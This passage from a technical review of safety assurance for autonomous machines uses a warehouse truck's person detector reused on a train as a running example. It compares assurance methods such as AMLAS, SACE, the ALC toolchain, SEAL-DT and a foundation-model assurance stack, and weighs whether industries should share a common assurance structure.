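| Contract and uncertainty | In at least 100 lux, standing people up to 5 m away, to within 0.3 m | Needs people 1,020 m away, by day and night | Fails |
| Units and reference point | Metres from the truck's front edge | Metres from the train's front edge | Correct |
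| Behaviour when "unknown" | Stop, which costs a few seconds | Stopping takes 50 s and can throw standing passengers to the floor | Fails |
| **Evidence** | | | |
| Evidence and its conditions | 3,000 approaches without a miss, in one warehouse | No trials at a railway's distances, speeds or weather | Fails |
| Who monitors each assumption | The computer checks data age; the site manager checks lighting and keeps the floor dry | The computer can still check data age, but nobody can light or dry a whole line | Fails |

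The contract entry alone would stop the sale, because the detector's stated range is about 200 times too short. The train maker could discover this by comparing two documents, without installing a camera. The record also separates problems that a day of measurement might solve, such as the brake delay, from those that need a different detector.

All of this depends on the truck's maker writing down the 5 metres. If the maker had written only "reports standing people", the contract entry would appear to hold for the train. A blank entry or a missing range therefore has to count as a failure until somebody supplies evidence.

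Ariane 501 is a useful check on the idea. The entry for the conditions assumed in leaving the number unprotected would have been "Ariane 4's trajectory", and whoever filled in the second column for Ariane 5 would have had to look up the new trajectory. This is easy to see in hindsight.

### Methods that tell engineers what to ask

AMLAS, the University of York's method behind SMIRK's safety case, covers a single learned component. Its six stages are safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument, and a failed check can send the engineers back to an earlier stage. In the data stage, as Imrie and colleagues summarise it, engineers set requirements for four properties:

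- Relevance: the data match the conditions of use. For example, they come from the same camera model that the machine will carry.
- Accuracy: the labels are correct. For a skin cancer detector, at least three experts might check each image.
- Balance: the data include a suitable share of each kind of case, such as similar numbers of weather records from every month.
- Completeness: the data cover all the conditions of use, such as both day and night for an outdoor camera.

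The warehouse images would fail on relevance and completeness when compared with railway conditions, so AMLAS would probably expose the detector's main problem if the train maker repeated the data stage. AMLAS addresses timing and the plant's physical limits less directly, because they reach the learned component through safety requirements passed down from the wider system.

The wording of those requirements matters when a component moves to another machine. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS for networks that learn by trial and error. These networks create their own training data by acting, so they replaced AMLAS's datasets with plans for training and testing, and applied the four properties to the simulator. Their simulated delivery vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in a risky zone. That is 2 seconds at 10 steps a second but 1 second at 20, so applying the limit to another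 machine requires knowing the original step length.

SACE, York's companion method, covers the whole autonomous system and leaves learned components to AMLAS. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. The questions about the truck are illustrations.

| Stage | What it would ask about the truck |
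|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Where does it work, and what may it do there by itself? |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which of its decisions could hurt somebody, and in what situations? |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How must it behave to stay safe, such as slowing at blind corners? |
| 4. Safety requirements | What does that behaviour require of the detector and the brakes? |
| 5. Design | Does each level of the design preserve those requirements? |
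| 6. Hazardous failures | What happens if the camera freezes? |
| 7. Operation outside the context | What happens if the truck rolls out into the yard? |
| 8. Verification | Which tests and analyses support the answers? |

The safety argument starts with two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. At certain points, engineers must also argue separately that a particular item, such as the list of hazardous scenarios, can be trusted. This is a good defence against carelessly completed lists.

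Stage 7 is the most useful for a move. Engineers have to show that the machine detects the boundary of its operating context, crosses it safely in both directions, and can keep risk low outside that context. These tasks correspond closely to the record's entries on monitoring, starting conditions and safe states. Timing has no stage of its own, so a limit on data age would appear only if engineers thought to write it as a safety requirement.

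SACE covers development and leaves safety management after deployment to others. A site manager's duty to keep the floor dry could therefore appear as an assumption in the safety case, but SACE would not cover the daily checks. Hawkins and colleagues first issued the guidance in 2022 and revised its verification stage in July 2026. The new version still leaves fuller examples to planned case studies and experiments, so users have little published evidence of how well the guidance works from start to finish.

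Neither method directly compares an old machine with a new one. Engineers who applied SACE to the train would start again at stage 1 and find the short detection range by writing requirements for a train. That is thorough, but it doesn't show them which parts of the truck's case they could keep.

### Software that keeps the record

A toolchain can automatically store the conditions behind each result. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes Vanderbilt University's ALC toolchain, which Hartsell and colleagues applied to several kinds of machine. Engineers draw the system as connected blocks. At every step, from collecting data to linking results with claims in an assurance case, the software saves the settings, data and network version so that others can repeat the step.

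A train maker with access to these files could look up every image used to train the detector and see that none shows a railway. Of the proposals, this one best answers the question of evidence and its conditions. But if the supplier keeps its training data private, the train maker must again rely on documents.

The toolchain can also train a monitor to detect unfamiliar images. In one version, a second network compresses and then reconstructs each image, making larger errors when the scene is unfamiliar. The monitor raises an alarm if these errors stay unusually large compared with those on a set of known images.

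Karsai and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car approaching a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h. The car's network was trained in light rain, and the monitor had to detect a change in the weather. They report few false alarms and short delays. However, the simulated rain changed only the images and did not affect how the car moved, so the test provides no evidence about wet brakes or a slippery road.

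The monitor took about as long to run as the network it watched. If the truck's braking module had to wait up to 90 ms for such a monitor, the longest latency would rise from 480 to 570 ms and exceed the 500 ms limit. This is one reason to keep timing and monitoring in the same record.

For physical state, the toolchain can calculate which states the machine might reach next and switch to a safer controller if any of them involves a collision. A small-scale car steered by a camera network at 1 m/s hit obstacles without this check and avoided them with it. In 20 runs with each of two controllers, the check added 7 to 20 ms on average. Even 20 runs without a collision would support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 15%. The description of the interfaces mentions message and data types, but not units, data age or an "unknown" value.

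### One structure, five simulated systems

The widest trial of a single structure comes from computer security. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for digital twins, which are computer models that track a real system using data from it. Each twin must include a declaration of ten things: its identity, what it represents, its current state, which observations may change that state and by what rule, how accurate and how fresh it is, the origin and uncertainty of its data, the policies it must follow, and which decisions it may influence.

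The framework also separates a requested action from an applied one. Before a requested action is applied, a guard checks whether the system can take it, whether anyone has authorised it and whether it is safe. Varlamis and colleagues used this structure in five simulations: a traffic signal that receives messages from vehicles, a search for unapproved wireless devices, a tank with a controlled water level, a burglary in a smart home, and a patient monitor in a hospital.

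In the hospital case, the patient monitor starts sending data to an unknown address, and the security software requests its disconnection. The guard blocks the request if the patient has no backup monitor and allows it if a backup is running. In another test, a careless version treated every request as if the system had already carried it out, and it disconnected the monitor with no backup in place.

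At the traffic signal, the guard blocked forged requests even when the detection software missed them. In one run, 50 forged messages arrived almost at once and overflowed the queue, so the software received only three of them, but none of the 50 changed the signal. Across 100 runs with varied settings, the software detected on average only 28% of attacks, yet none got through. These results support the design of the guard much more than that of the detector.

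All 52 planned test conditions and 114 software tests passed. But every system was simulated with invented values and without the timing of real hardware, the detectors followed simple rules instead of learning from data, and nobody outside the project has checked the results. The results show that one set of headings can describe five unlike systems, but they provide no evidence that any of the five is safe.

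None of those simulations reused a trained component from another, but the traffic signal's limit on message age illustrates the risk of doing so. The signal accepts messages up to 2 seconds old, and in 2 seconds the truck travels 4 metres and the train 80. If the truck used the same limit, it could hit a person 3 metres away before its data counted as stale.

### Interfaces that carry their own limits

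The Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is aimed at systems that use large general-purpose models. It has three parts and a run-time supervisor:

1. Large models help to build an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions, but do not control the machine directly.
2. Engineers test the machine's behaviour against written rules. One existing tool, TARGET, turns traffic regulations into a structured language and then into driving scenarios. Another, SAFE, builds scenarios from accident reports.
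3. Engineers prove what they can about the parts that are simple enough, and about the contracts between them.
4. A Simplex supervisor uses the results while the machine runs. Proofs determine which limits it enforces, and tests help to set the thresholds at which it steps in.

A large model may propose rules, tests or code at any of these stages, but each proposal must pass an independent check wherever engineers can define correctness.

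Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, all the later reasoning in their approach can be logically correct and still wrong about the world. They propose attaching the interface items they recommend, such as uncertainty and the region of validity, to each report, along with a history of its conversions. The truck's detector might then report "person, 4 metres ahead, valid up to 5 metres". As soon as engineers connected that detector to a train, well before the train moved, the train's software could compare the region of validity with the 1,020 metres it needs.

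This covers nearly all of the record's interface entries and several others. It is also the proposal least tested as a whole. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, and the studies they cite concern separate parts, such as TARGET or a particular supervisor. They say that combining proofs, test statistics and field records into one claim about a system is an unsolved problem, and they warn against merging such different evidence into a single score.

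The table compares the proposals by what they record, and by whether they would expose the detector's 5-metre range.

| Proposal | Time | Physical state | Interfaces | Would it expose the 5-metre range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Through requirements from the wider system | Data must cover the conditions of use | Descriptions of the system and component | Yes, if the train maker repeats the data stage |
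| SACE | As a safety requirement, if engineers write one | Operating context, its boundary and what happens beyond it | Requirements for each level of the design | Probably, while engineers write the train's requirements |
| ALC toolchain | Measured running times | Plant equations and reachable states | Message and data types | Yes, if the supplier shares its training records |
| SEAL-DT | Freshness, delays and queues | Current state, with its accuracy and uncertainty | Permitted observations and authority to act | Only if somebody declares it |
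| Foundation Model Assurance Stack | Response times and periods of validity | Explicit scene description and safety limits | Assumptions, units, uncertainty, validity and "unknown" | In principle, from the interface itself |

### Should industries share a core?

Much of the case for a common core is that it would save work. A supplier that sells one detector to makers of trucks, cars and trains has to describe it three times, and each description may leave out a different limitation. The ALC toolchain has been used on a simulated car, an underwater vehicle and a small-scale car, which suggests that tools also benefit from a common format. People who can judge both a neural network and a braking system are probably scarce, and they could work in more industries if they didn't have to learn a new layout for each one.

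Regulators seem open to a shared structure. Abeywickrama and colleagues concluded that the concerns shared by six UK bodies offer "a foundation for a unified approach to assurance". Workshop participants made two requests that any of the six could make of any robot: that an assurance case cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and that tests show the safety system is independent of the AI.

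Critics can object that a general form hides hazards specific to one domain. For example, a form written by car engineers might record how far away the system detects an obstacle. A train must also determine whether the obstacle is on its own track, and the form would have no line for that. The twelve-entry record also has gaps. It has no entry for deliberate attack, for instance, so it would not show that a new machine accepts forged messages.

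Supporters can reply that every checklist has gaps, including the ones in domain standards, and that each domain can add lines to a common form. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the criticism, because an engineer with a deadline may treat a completed form as a completed hazard analysis. It is safer to use the common form alongside the domain's own analysis than in place of it.

Another objection is that each society and industry chooses its own level of acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues accept this, and SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. They point out that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from one with a human operator, so even a direct comparison with the old machine may not establish whether the new one is safe enough. A shared structure can let each domain set its own target. However, a number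 such as one miss in 1,000 could still start to look like an approved target once it has appeared in enough records.

The third objection is that a common form encourages copying. A form can look complete before anyone has confirmed its contents. All five of SEAL-DT's simulations passed their checks, for example, but Varlamis and colleagues say that experts still have to supply real values, such as which hospital devices are essential. A less careful company could present a similar package as evidence of safety.

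Copying also happens without a common form, as SMIRK's borrowed 93% shows. Supporters can also argue that recording numbers and conditions makes copying easier to catch, because an assessor will notice a 5-metre detection range in a train's safety case. This argument is convincing for measured quantities, but much less so for a sentence such as "the hazard analysis is complete", which looks the same whether or not anybody did the analysis.

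### A common method with local content

A third position, between the two camps, is that industries should share the method and keep the content separate. The Warwick working parties divided transport assurance this way, ISO/IEC TS 22440 leaves each industry to set its own targets, and ADF-EA uses one core with new contracts for each device. This position is the best supported of the three because trials so far have successfully reused headings and procedures but needed new values nearly every time.

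Varlamis and colleagues propose a small common kernel for their five systems, containing identifiers, the format of event records, labels for who may see what, and the means of detecting altered evidence. Each system would keep its own physical behaviour, sensor models and rules for what counts as safe. They warn that merging too early would hide important differences, but that never merging would let the separate versions diverge.

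An entry can go into the common part if its meaning stays the same when the plant changes. Data age is measured in seconds on every machine, so its definition can be common, but the permitted maximum has to be local. The guard in SEAL-DT is divided the same way. All five systems share the instruction "apply the action only if it is safe", but "safe" means that the water level is within its limits in one system and that the patient has a working monitor in another.

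This division works only if the common part defines its terms precisely. Varlamis and colleagues caution that measurements with similar names can refer to different things in different systems. The truck's miss rate of one in 1,000 is per approach. If the record left out "per approach", a train maker might read the rate as one miss in 1,000 hours, although the truck misses somebody about once every 100 hours.
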